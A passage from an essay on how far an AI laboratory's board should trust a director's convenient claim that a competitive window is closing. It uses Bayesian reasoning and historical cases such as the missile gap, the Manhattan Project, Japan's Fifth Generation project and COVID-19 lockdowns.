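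Random assignment makes the groups' earlier beliefs similar on average. But Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, point out that the experimental treatment often changes other things besides motivation. Campbell and Kay's climate experiment is open to this criticism. A Republican who sees a temperature forecast next to a proposal for a carbon tax may infer that the forecast comes from political opponents and trust it less for that reason, which may be a mistake but need not be wishful thinking.

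Other experiments are harder to explain without motivation. Whether a stranger will be one's partner or opponent gives no information about how much history he knows, so the quiz result probably reflects what the participants wanted. Kunda also had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men, who had presumably heard much the same things about coffee, showed no such difference. In three experiments in *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995), people produced flattering theories of what makes someone successful only when their self-esteem was threatened.

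When researchers induce people to argue against their own opinions, those opinions usually shift towards the position they argued for. In a 1978 experiment by Cooper, Zanna and Taves, the opinions of people who had taken a tranquilliser did not shift. A tranquilliser has no bearing on whether an opinion is true, so the shift must depend partly on discomfort.

These experiments therefore show that motivated reasoning is real, but the bias they found was limited, and they cannot show how much it contributes to any actual dispute about AI. AI researchers are not randomly assigned to their jobs. Someone who joined a laboratory because they expected AI to advance quickly now has a salary and shares that make that expectation convenient, but they held it before they had either.

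## How much should convenience count against a claim of urgency?

The board will probably never find out how much the director's wishes influenced the six-month figure, but it can work out how much to rely on the director's word by asking how likely the director would have been to say the same thing if there were no hurry.

### What a speaker's word is worth

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance equals odds of 1:4. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

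Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* illustrates this with an invented disease that one in five patients has. A test comes out positive for 90% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises the odds that a patient is sick from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Only the ratio matters, so a positive result would be just as informative if the rates were 45% and 15%.

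A listener can treat a speaker's word as a test of this kind. Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional accounts of argument strength leave out the speaker's reliability. The Bayesian approach can include it.

Suppose the board initially sees a 20% chance that the window is real, meaning that the laboratory would lose a valuable opportunity by waiting for the reviewers. A consultant with nothing to gain either way would report such a window 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the consultant's report changes the odds from 1:4 to 8:4 and raises the probability to 67%. The director, who wants to release the model anyway, would announce a closing window 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. That likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so the director's announcement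 raises the probability from 20% to 27%.

The director's claim is much weaker evidence for the window because it is convenient, but that does not make it evidence against the window. Even if the director would claim urgency whatever the facts, the board's estimate that the window is real would stay at 20%. The board would still think the window was probably not real, but only because it thought so before the director spoke.

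In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the philosopher Kevin Klement argues that a belief's origin counts against it only if the method behind it is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces mostly false beliefs. An example is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. Wishful thinking is merely unreliable, like consulting a magic eight-ball. The likelihood ratio is a more exact guide than this definition. If only one window in five is real, a director who always claims urgency will be wrong four times out of five, but the claim still won't be evidence against any particular window, because the director would make it either way.

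The 60% figure matters most because it measures how readily the director claims urgency without good grounds. If it were 30%, the same statement would raise the probability to 43%. Board members who have worked with the director for years can estimate this figure from how many of the director's past emergencies were real.

Hearing the same claim from more people in the laboratory adds less evidence than it seems to. Three executives who judged independently, each with the director's ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability to 46%. But if they share the director's hopes and have read the same memo, they will probably agree with the director whether or not the window is real, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

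### When a bare assertion backfires

The director's claim should make the board less confident if it comes without evidence that the director would probably have shown had the window been real. Suppose the director can usually get good evidence of a real window and is eager to show it. The 90% might then consist of 70% in which the director shows evidence and 20% in which the director only asserts the claim. Convincing evidence is harder to find when the window is not real, so the 60% might consist of 10% with evidence and 50% without.

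A bare assertion then has a ratio of 20 to 50, or 0.4, and lowers the probability from 20% to about 9%. An assertion with evidence raises it to about 64%. The earlier 27% is a weighted average of these two probabilities, so it applies to someone who knows what the director claimed but not whether the director gave evidence.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) uses a game called the Stick Contest to test whether people reason this way. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see the sticks. One wants the verdict "longer" and the other "shorter", and each may show the judge one stick. If the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick, the other four are probably no longer than that, so the average may well be below five inches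 even though the stick itself seems to favour "longer".

The 723 participants first said which stick they expected a contestant to show, and then acted as judge. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a weak stick, their belief in the contestant's side fell to an average of 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral, while the rest averaged 50.1. The researchers did not assign people to these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as motivation.

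Missing evidence counts against a claim only if the speaker would have had it and could have shown it. Barnett and colleagues note that a reference praising only someone's handwriting is damning only if the referee knows that person's work well. If an informant's safety really prevents the director from sharing documents, the board can infer little from their absence, and 27% is a better estimate than 9%.

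### Suspicious convergence

The director claims that there is a deadline and that releasing the model now is best for safety. Releasing it now would also raise the value of the director's shares. Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, the source of the example of Oliver and his opera, explains why such coincidences should be rare.

When someone scores every available option by two standards, the scores often go together to some extent, but the option that comes top by one standard usually doesn't come top by the other. For example, people who serve fast tend to be better at tennis, yet the fastest servers are not the best players. One reason is that there are trade-offs at the extremes, since an athlete who trains only for throwing will lose some speed in running. Another is chance, because only one option comes top by the first standard while many others are very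 good, and one of those will probably do well enough on everything else to come top by the second. In an earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis describes how this looks on a chart. The points form an ellipse, which bulges at the end instead of narrowing to a tip, so the highest point is usually not the one furthest to the right.

The chance that the same option is best by both standards falls sharply as the number of options grows. Suppose both sets of scores follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. The chance is then 58% with two options, 18% with ten, and 11% with twenty. With a hundred options, the correlation would need to be about 0.91 for the chance to reach 50%.

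Convergence is therefore unsurprising when there are few options or when the two standards are nearly the same. Lewis adds that it is more likely when extreme scores are common, because one option can then be far ahead of the rest. Modest claims are also less suspicious. A vegan who says that the diet is best for animals and generally good for health and the environment is much more believable than one who says it is best for all three and also tastes best.

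The director has given the board only two options, releasing the model now or letting the rival set the terms. With only two, it wouldn't be very surprising if the more profitable option were also the safer one. But the board can think of others, such as a one-month review, a release to a few customers, an agreement with the rival, or publishing the proposed terms without the model. With ten options, it would be more surprising if the most profitable were also the safest, so the director needs to explain why it would be.

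Lewis noticed that people arguing for convergence tend to stop early. Some donors who had long supported charities for animals or the global poor came to accept that the far future mattered most, then argued that their old charities were also best for the far future. They named a long-term benefit of the charity and said that trying to help the future directly was very speculative. But the long-term benefit was speculative too, and they didn't compare the two. They also tended to recommend the same projects within their field as before, although a new goal should have favoured different ones. Lewis admits to having argued this way about global poverty.

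The board can look for the same pattern in the director's plan. If the release was meant to bring in revenue and is now meant to set safety terms, some of the details should have changed. The laboratory might now publish its standards first, or offer its safety tools to competitors. If the date, the price and the product are unchanged, safety probably had little to do with choosing them.

### Bias or inside knowledge?

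The director could reply that people who work in AI believe in the deadline because they know more than the board does. Oliver could likewise say that opera lovers recommend opera because they understand what it does for people. Lewis suggests several ways to tell inside knowledge from bias, but each needs evidence about many people, not just one.

The order in which people encountered the ideas can be a clue to bias. If people who loved opera before they thought about human welfare are more likely to make Oliver's claim than people who thought about welfare first, then something other than the evidence is influencing one of the groups. A similar test in AI would compare engineers who encountered the argument for racing before they joined a laboratory with engineers who joined first. If those who joined first accepted the argument more often, that would suggest bias, but wouldn't show which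 group had it.

Which way people change their minds may also be informative. If the best reasoners tend to switch from supporting opera to supporting malaria charities, that counts against opera. But Lewis warns that this pattern can arise even when the evidence favours neither side. People usually hear of a well-known cause before an obscure one, so most converts to the obscure cause will have supported the well-known one first. People who find the obscure cause will also tend to be unusually well informed. In AI, news coverage distorts our impression of how opinion is moving, because a researcher who resigns in alarm attracts more attention than one who gradually stops worrying.

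Finally, one can check whether insiders have done better than outsiders in related areas, for example by anticipating changes in expert opinion. This test seems the most useful for a board, because the board can compare the director's old forecasts about competitors with what happened, without guessing at anyone's psychology.

### Evidence that makes the motive matter less

Judging a claim by its origin is a fallacy only in some circumstances. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example of the fallacy in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later brought this up when other countries considered bans. The argument fails because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

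Boudry thinks origins matter a great deal when such evidence is missing. People at a Ouija board feel a cup move as it spells out words, and some conclude that a spirit is moving it. When they learn that they are moving it themselves, with tiny muscle movements they don't notice, they lose their reason for believing in the spirit, although its existence remains logically possible.

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) uses probability to explain why good evidence makes its source less important. Suppose a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night should not change that figure, because the night affects the pavement only through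 the sprinkler.

An expert's opinion usually depends on the truth in a similar way, through the evidence the expert has seen. A listener who has seen and understood all of that evidence has little more to learn from the opinion. Once the board has the rival's test results and has confirmed that they are genuine, it also has little more to learn from the director's motives.

In practice a listener rarely sees everything behind an argument. Yudkowsky concedes that a good expert is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and that judging one step of an argument may take intuitions built up over thirty years. A reader of the essay added that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Motives can also affect which questions people ask. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) imagines a drug company whose scientists honestly and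 thoroughly rule out the side effect most likely to stop a drug from being sold, but think about it so much that they miss a different one. Every result they publish is correct, but an independent laboratory might have looked at other side effects.

AI deadlines fall somewhere between the smoking and Ouija board examples. The company's board can check a rival's published results, but the director's premises about setting terms for other companies depend mostly on judgement. The director's motive therefore still matters when assessing those premises, even after the board has confirmed that the rival is six months behind.

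### The trouble with accusing people of bias

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues in *Caution On Bias Arguments*, on Slate Star Codex, that accusations of bias usually do more harm than good. Anyone can think of a bias to explain any opinion. Supporters of a moon colony may have seen too many science-fiction films, and opponents may dislike the president who proposed it. Similarly, people who expect AGI soon may profit from the excitement, as critics of short timelines alleged in 2019, and people who expect it later may have skills that AGI would make worthless.

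People are also quicker to notice bias against their own side. When researchers showed partisans a video on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that was meant to be neutral, each side thought it favoured the other. And the people with the most at stake are often the best informed. Alexander imagines King Edward debating with a Jew whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has far more to lose, but it would be terrible to discount his opinion for that reason. Employees of AI laboratories pose a milder version of this problem, since they have much to gain from rapid progress and also see it firsthand.

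Accusations of bias also give the accused nothing to act on. When someone asks Alexander whether he holds an opinion because of his liberal Jewish upbringing, he probably already knew about his upbringing, and when he reconsiders the opinion, it still seems right.

He does allow some arguments from bias. It is fair to mention a bias that would surprise the listener, such as a drug's manufacturer having run the trial that supports it. It is also fair if somebody has measured the bias or the listener can turn to a less biased source. Friends who trust each other can raise the subject in private. He thinks looking for one's own biases is most valuable, because people know themselves better than strangers do and are less likely to invent something.

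Drug trials meet several of these conditions. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a study of how far general practitioners trust trial conclusions, cites several earlier studies in which industry-funded trials reported positive conclusions more often than other trials did. Doctors can respond by relying more on trials without industry funding. Similarly, the board can ask an outside evaluator about the rival. That helps the board more than a reminder that the director wants to release the model, which everyone in the room already knows.

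Alexander's point that people should already have allowed for familiar biases fits the Bayesian calculation well. The 27% figure already accounts for the director's wish to release, so a board member who brings it up again at the next meeting has given no reason to go lower. But people can all be biased without being equally unreliable. The consultant may also be biased and still have a likelihood ratio of 8, compared with the director's 1.5. Alexander's objections are most convincing when people could examine the evidence instead, but a board that has only the director's word has to decide how far to trust it.

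The director has more options than the board. Alexander suspects that he is biased against communism because some communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books and looks for good communist arguments. The director could similarly ask someone who wants the review to make the best case for it. Klement describes another way people can check themselves, using the example of a mathematician who may trust a new proof because their proofs are usually right, but should trust it less if they remember writing it under stress or in a hurry. People who believe that they are running out of time to act are often stressed and hurried too.

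### Calm can be convenient too

The head of the review team tells the board that the rival is nowhere near catching up and there is plenty of time. That may be true, but the team will lose its contract if the board skips the review. Suppose the head of the team would say there was no hurry 90% of the time if the window were not real, and 60% of the time even if it were. Starting again from 20%, the board should end up with these probabilities that the window is real:

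| Speaker | After "the window is closing" | After "there is no hurry" |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant, with nothing to gain | 67% | 5% |
| Director, who would welcome urgency | 27% | 6% |
| Head of the review team, who would welcome calm | 50% | 14% |

The reviewer's reassurance lowers the probability from 20% to only 14%, but the same reassurance from the director would lower it to 6%. Someone who speaks against their own interest can be almost as informative as the consultant.

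Many other people in arguments about AI have reasons to prefer the view that the matter isn't urgent. A company that faces new regulation benefits if legislators think dangerous systems are decades away. The Republicans in Campbell and Kay's study were less likely to accept a climate forecast when the remedy was regulation, and somebody who would hate a pause in AI development might doubt the danger for a similar reason. Many people would prefer not to change their plans.

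Sometimes a claim helps a speaker in one way and hurts them in another. Google reported in October that AI was not yet significantly speeding up its research. This finding may have helped it avoid demands for stricter safeguards, but a company hoping to impress investors would have preferred to report the opposite. Outsiders can't tell which way to adjust for such mixed motives, so they have to rely on the evidence.

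A person can also find it convenient to be alarmed about one thing and calm about another. The director is alarmed about the rival but calm about flaws in the model, so a board that discounts the director's warning about the rival should also discount the assurance that the model is safe enough to release without a review. Similarly, a campaigner for a pause may be alarmed about an AI takeover but calm about patients who would have to wait longer for a cure.

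## How have past claims of a closing window turned out?

Board members can estimate how readily the director claims urgency by recalling the director's past emergencies. There is also a record of claims that nations were racing for a weapon or a technology, and in a few famous cases historians can compare what people feared with what the other side was doing.

### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and physicists abroad soon saw that this might make a bomb possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about it. The letter noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. If Germany got the bomb first, there might be nothing to deter Hitler from using it, so his opponents needed to have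 one by the time he did.

This evidence fell well short of proof, but the fear was reasonable. Germany had uranium, excellent physicists and a government that was about to start a war. The fear also wasn't especially convenient for the scientists who raised it, many of whom were refugees who would have preferred that nobody make such a weapon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied bomb programme, to deter Hitler from using a bomb.

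The German army had decided by 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, but the Allies did not know this until an American intelligence mission found convincing evidence in November 1944. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes an interview in which Rotblat recalls doubting that his presence on the Allied bomb project was justified, but staying because the Germans might find a shortcut. When he learned that they had given up, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

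*Rotblat Account* describes why others stayed. Among those with qualms, the most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. They would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most of the scientists had no qualms and were content to let others decide. Rotblat also remembers General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

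Ending the war with Japan may have been a good reason to continue, but it was a new argument. It depended on the likely toll of an invasion and the other ways to make Japan surrender, and the fear of Hitler had no bearing on either. Secrecy made the change harder to notice. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so he let people think he was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat wrote this account forty years later, about people he disagreed with, so it is only a rough guide to how common each reason was.

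### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America, and then launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States expected to have 65 in 1961. Many analysts feared that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground and leave too few to strike back. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a declassified assessment, treats 1961 as the critical year because America planned to have many better-protected missile sites after then.

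The figure of 500 came from an earlier scare about bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Air Force analysts had predicted 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because observers counted 28 at an air show. CIA analysts then worked out from the tail numbers that the factory was building bombers in batches of five rather than ten. After Sputnik, Kaplan writes, Air Force Intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. Hardly anyone reconsidered the underlying assumption that the Soviets wanted to be able to disarm America.

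A CIA history in the same volume compares the estimates issued in February 1960 with the number of launchers that the Soviets turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force estimate | Most agencies' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The estimates for mid-1961 were at least 35 times too high. By then the United States was ahead, and may have been since 1959.

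Some evidence at the time pointed this way. In November 1958 a panel of experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by the following July, but by August there had been only 15. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles might require half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. Air Force officers replied that American intelligence was missing things. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, gave briefings about missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

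The reply was plausible in 1959, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. It became much less plausible after August 1960, when the first fully successful spy satellite returned more usable photographs than all 24 spy-plane flights together. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. British analysts had already judged the ICBM programme more accurately, using much the same raw intelligence.

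Greg Thielmann explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that part of the error came from comparing the agencies' estimates of how many missiles the Soviets *could* build with how many the Americans *planned* to build. Until January 1960, the Defense Department did not use estimates of what the Soviets would probably do.

The Air Force benefited from the alarm, since higher estimates of Soviet missiles justified more American bombers and missiles. Senator Stuart Symington, who had presidential ambitions, got his figures from an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap in his own campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also benefited. He boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. A rival that is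 behind can therefore supply evidence that it is ahead, because it wants to look strong.

None of this proves that the Americans were lying. Thielmann thinks it is hard to reach definite conclusions about their motives. In a recording played at the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon".

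Suspicion of motives also led people to discount the best estimate. In August 1960 the Army and Navy predicted about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force predicted about 200. Fifty was still far too many, but it was the closest figure anyone offered. According to Kaplan, few people took it seriously, because the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and would benefit if the threat was small. People were probably right about those motives, but the motives had no bearing on how many missiles the Soviets would have.

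The alarm helped to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. It also led to more spy flights, and in May 1960 the Soviets shot down one of the planes and captured its pilot. By about March 1961 senior officials knew there was no gap, but the United States still built 1,000 ICBMs. The historian Timothy Naftali told the panel that Kennedy asked McNamara why the country had to buy so many. The answer was political, since nobody wanted to risk falling behind if the Soviets later began a major programme. Kaplan thinks the American build-up may have spurred the Soviets to match it, though he adds that others think they would have done so anyway.

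### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to create AI with computers that would run logic programs on many processors at once. Americans had to judge the project by its plan, its budget and Japan's success in other industries, because there were no working machines yet. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded AI companies, co-wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a popular book that urged America to respond.

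At about this time, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was seeking money for a Strategic Computing Program. *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019) describes how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won over Congress by promising specific military uses, such as an AI assistant for pilots. His colleague Robert Kahn had wanted to develop the basic technology first and let the uses follow. The Japanese project also helped persuade Congress, according to Alex Roland, who co-wrote a history of the programme (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). According to War on the Rocks, DARPA spent over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, before it collapsed.

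American companies set up joint research consortia. To make such research easier, Congress in 1984 relaxed antitrust law, which normally discourages competitors from working together. Britain, France and West Germany had research projects of their own. Some people who wanted more computer research were openly grateful for the competition. One wrote, in a paper from that period that the Nautilus Institute (2012) later put online, that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for rapid advances. This is unusually plain evidence that the threat was welcome, though it does not show that the writer exaggerated it.

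Japan's project cost about $400 million and is widely considered a failure, though it had some benefits. Watkins reproduces a 1992 New York Times report that it had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. The people who raised the alarm were right that computing would become vital to armies and economies, and AI eventually became as important as they had hoped. But their argument for urgency was poor, because they were wrong about when this would happen and who was close to succeeding.

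This false alarm was also much less dangerous than the missile gap. Research funding produces trained people and better computers even if the rival fails, whereas a thousand nuclear missiles are hard to use for anything else.

### COVID-19 in March 2020

In early March 2020, epidemiologists warned that governments had only days to act against COVID-19. Infections were doubling every few days, and hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Britain. On the strength of these warnings, governments closed schools and businesses and ordered people to stay at home, with far less scrutiny than such drastic measures would normally receive.

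The epidemiologists gained attention, but the politicians who had to decide on a lockdown had strong reasons to hope the warnings were wrong. A lockdown would damage the economy and restrict their voters' freedom.

Britain locked down on 23 March 2020. According to modelling cited in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core Decision-Making and Political Governance* (2025), locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

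If infections grow steadily until a lockdown and then shrink at a fixed rate, total deaths are roughly proportional to the number of infections on the day it starts, which is why a week could matter so much. Locking down a week earlier halves the deaths if infections double every seven days, and cuts them by three-quarters if they double every three and a half days. The Inquiry's figure is close to the first case, which makes sense because many people had already begun to stay at home before the lockdown.

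The figure depends on a model, and some researchers dispute it. The statistician Simon Wood has argued from the timing of deaths that infections in Britain were probably falling before 23 March, in which case the lockdown had less effect than assumed in the model. The figure also covers only deaths, and leaves out the lost schooling, lost income and loneliness that lockdowns caused. The Inquiry also thought that earlier and milder restrictions might have made a lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. There was therefore a stronger case for acting quickly than for any particular measure.

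Unlike the supposed missile gap, this deadline depended on a process that many people could measure. Doctors in several countries were counting cases and deaths every day, so a forecast that deaths would double in a week could be checked a week later. Governments could also lift the restrictions if the forecast was wrong, though people would not get back the time they had lost.

### When suspicion of AI timelines misfired

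In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued in an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam" that funding, rivalry and secrecy were making people's AI timelines too short. She began with an organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, and that many of its reasons were secret because revealing them would bring AGI sooner. A colleague called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

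Taylor argued that leaders of large projects must promise large results to get funding. In 2009 the founder of what became the Human Brain Project predicted a simulated human brain within ten years. The project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure.

As examples of rivalry, she cited the missile gap and the Fifth Generation project. She had heard people argue that "we" had to build AGI first because others would build it soon and make it unsafe, and that "we" had to discuss strategy in private so that others would not get the wrong ideas. She thought such claims usually rested on frightening stories rather than evidence. She also argued that people in the field punished its critics. AI researchers had shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked their methods in 1965, and she saw something similar in the hostile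 replies to Gary Marcus, who argued that deep learning (the method behind modern AI) could not reason.

Taylor said she had suggestive evidence rather than proof, and that technical arguments about timelines still mattered. In the comments she denied arguing that business was wrong about timelines and so the opposite must be true. But she also said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for early AGI had merit. Her suspicion therefore rested partly on a technical judgement that the essay did not defend.

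Many replies were critical. Scott Alexander, who soon afterwards published his general case against bias arguments, objected to calling sincere but biased reasoning a "scam". He also said that most people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, not businesses. When he added that somebody could write an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines, Taylor replied that she could not have written one.

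Another commenter argued that researchers were biased towards long timelines instead. In the commenter's view, those who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding were afraid of hype, and long timelines made them look suitably sceptical. The commenter listed prominent researchers who had said AGI was far away, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

One reader noted in a reply that Taylor had called the missile gap a lie by the Air Force, although the source she linked described failed intelligence and political manipulation. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor she had quoted as a critic of Marcus, agreed with much of the essay but said she had taken him slightly out of context. She apologised and added a note. Other readers discussed how to check secret reasons, for example through an arbiter both sides trusted.

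Part of the thread did discuss object-level evidence. Taylor had drafted a model comparing human-level AI with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. She was 99% sure that the number of lifetimes of experience needed to train human-level AI would be more than 10,000 times the number of games AlphaZero had needed. A commenter put the chance nearer 50% and asked why she was so confident. She answered that acting strategically in the world for about a month would be much harder for deep learning than playing one game of Go. This disagreement was more useful than the argument about motives, because later events could help settle it.

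The writer Sarah Constantin replied in 2019 that a public backlash against AI was inevitable and would cause legitimate research to lose its funding. About six years later, she wrote in the same thread that she had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. She said that AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been directionally correct that people underrated it, though "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what was coming.

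By late 2026 there was strong evidence for her correction. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

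These results are strong evidence against Taylor's technical judgement. Deep learning did lead to systems that reason. Developers added a good deal to the methods of 2019, however, and critics such as Marcus can fairly say they had called for additions. Anyone who used her essay as a reason to expect little from AI made a serious mistake.

The date of AGI itself is still unknown. Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected it within ten years, which means by 2029. The forecast from the organisation with secret reasons runs to 2039. An agent that falls short on more than half of freelance projects does not yet do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. At the recent rate of improvement, though, the executives may well turn out to be right.

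AI's progress doesn't show that Taylor was wrong about incentives either. If an executive in 2019 would have predicted AGI within ten years regardless of the evidence, that executive was just as biased even if the prediction comes true. One correct forecast is weak evidence of good judgement, because someone who always says "soon" will eventually be right. Progress also doesn't show whether the organisation's secret reasons were good. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't show whether the people who wanted to build AGI first would make it safer than their rivals would.

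### Why these cases give no base rate

The proportion of false alarms among these cases is a poor starting probability for the next claim. Even if historians had drawn four cases at random and found two false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 7% to 93%. These cases were also not drawn at random. People remember them because they make good stories, and an enormous false alarm makes a better story than a warning that people quietly heeded.

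Suppose half of 200 claims are sound, and 20% of the false ones become famous but only 5% of the sound ones. The famous cases would then be 20 false claims and 5 sound ones, and someone who read only about those would conclude that 80% of such claims are false, although the true figure is 50%.

Many claims are also hard to classify. The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939 but obsolete in 1944. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it can look like a false alarm afterwards. Even when the outcome of a past claim is clear, applying it to AI requires judging whether a race to build AI is more like a race to build missiles or an epidemic.

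Scholars of war have studied closing windows more systematically, because a state that is losing its military advantage may be tempted to attack while it can still win. In *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that states seldom act on this temptation. The United States had a large advantage over the Soviet Union for much of the early Cold War, and in 1961 the Soviet Union did not expect to win a nuclear war, but the United States never used its advantage to attack. Germany did not attack France in 1905, when France's ally Russia was weak from its defeat by Japan, but went to war in 1914, after Russia had largely recovered.

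Stephen Van Evera argued in *Causes of War* (1999) that shifts in power make war more likely and also damage diplomacy. A declining state hurries negotiations and distrusts any agreement, because it expects its rival to break the agreement once the rival is stronger. He also thought that leaders often exaggerate such dangers, so even an imagined window can cause a war.

The two views are more compatible than they look. Suppose states go to war over 5 out of 100 windows, and 3 other wars have different causes. Only 5% of windows lead to war, as Lebow would expect, but more than 60% of wars involve a window. Someone who studies only wars will therefore overestimate how often a window makes people act.

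People can be right that a window is closing and still make a terrible decision because of it. In 1941 Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the size of America's to about 30% by 1944, and an American oil embargo was depleting their fuel reserves. They were right that waiting would make Japan weaker. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December and surrendered less than four years later.

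## Are the arguments for racing ahead with AI sound or convenient?

Two arguments for developing AI quickly have been influential. One is that AGI will be safer if it comes soon, before the world has built up a large stock of unused computing power. The other is that the United States is racing China and so must not hold its companies back with regulation. Both conclusions suit the companies that build AI, so those companies' support is weaker evidence than usual, but outsiders can check many of the premises.

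### The compute overhang argument

In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that AGI should come soon and that its takeoff should be slow. He wrote that a slow takeoff would be safer because people would have more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt. He thought short timelines would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would probably lead to "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

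Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not anyone uses them for AI. If developers waited ten years and then discovered how to build AGI, they could immediately run it on an enormous stock of hardware. If they build it as soon as the hardware allows, the first AGI will need so much computing power that nobody can run many copies, and further progress will have to wait for factories to make more chips.

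Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz wrote the strongest version of this argument later in 2023. Neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the conclusion. They agreed that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be safer, but thought a slow takeoff was more likely if AGI came soon. They also argued that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then run safety tests on very powerful systems, regulators can respond to dangers they can see, and the public can get used to the technology.

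They also expected coordination to become harder. In 2023 there were only a handful of frontier developers, all Western, and most said they took the dangers of AI seriously. Altman was therefore arguing partly that the chance to agree on safety measures would shrink as more companies and countries entered the field.

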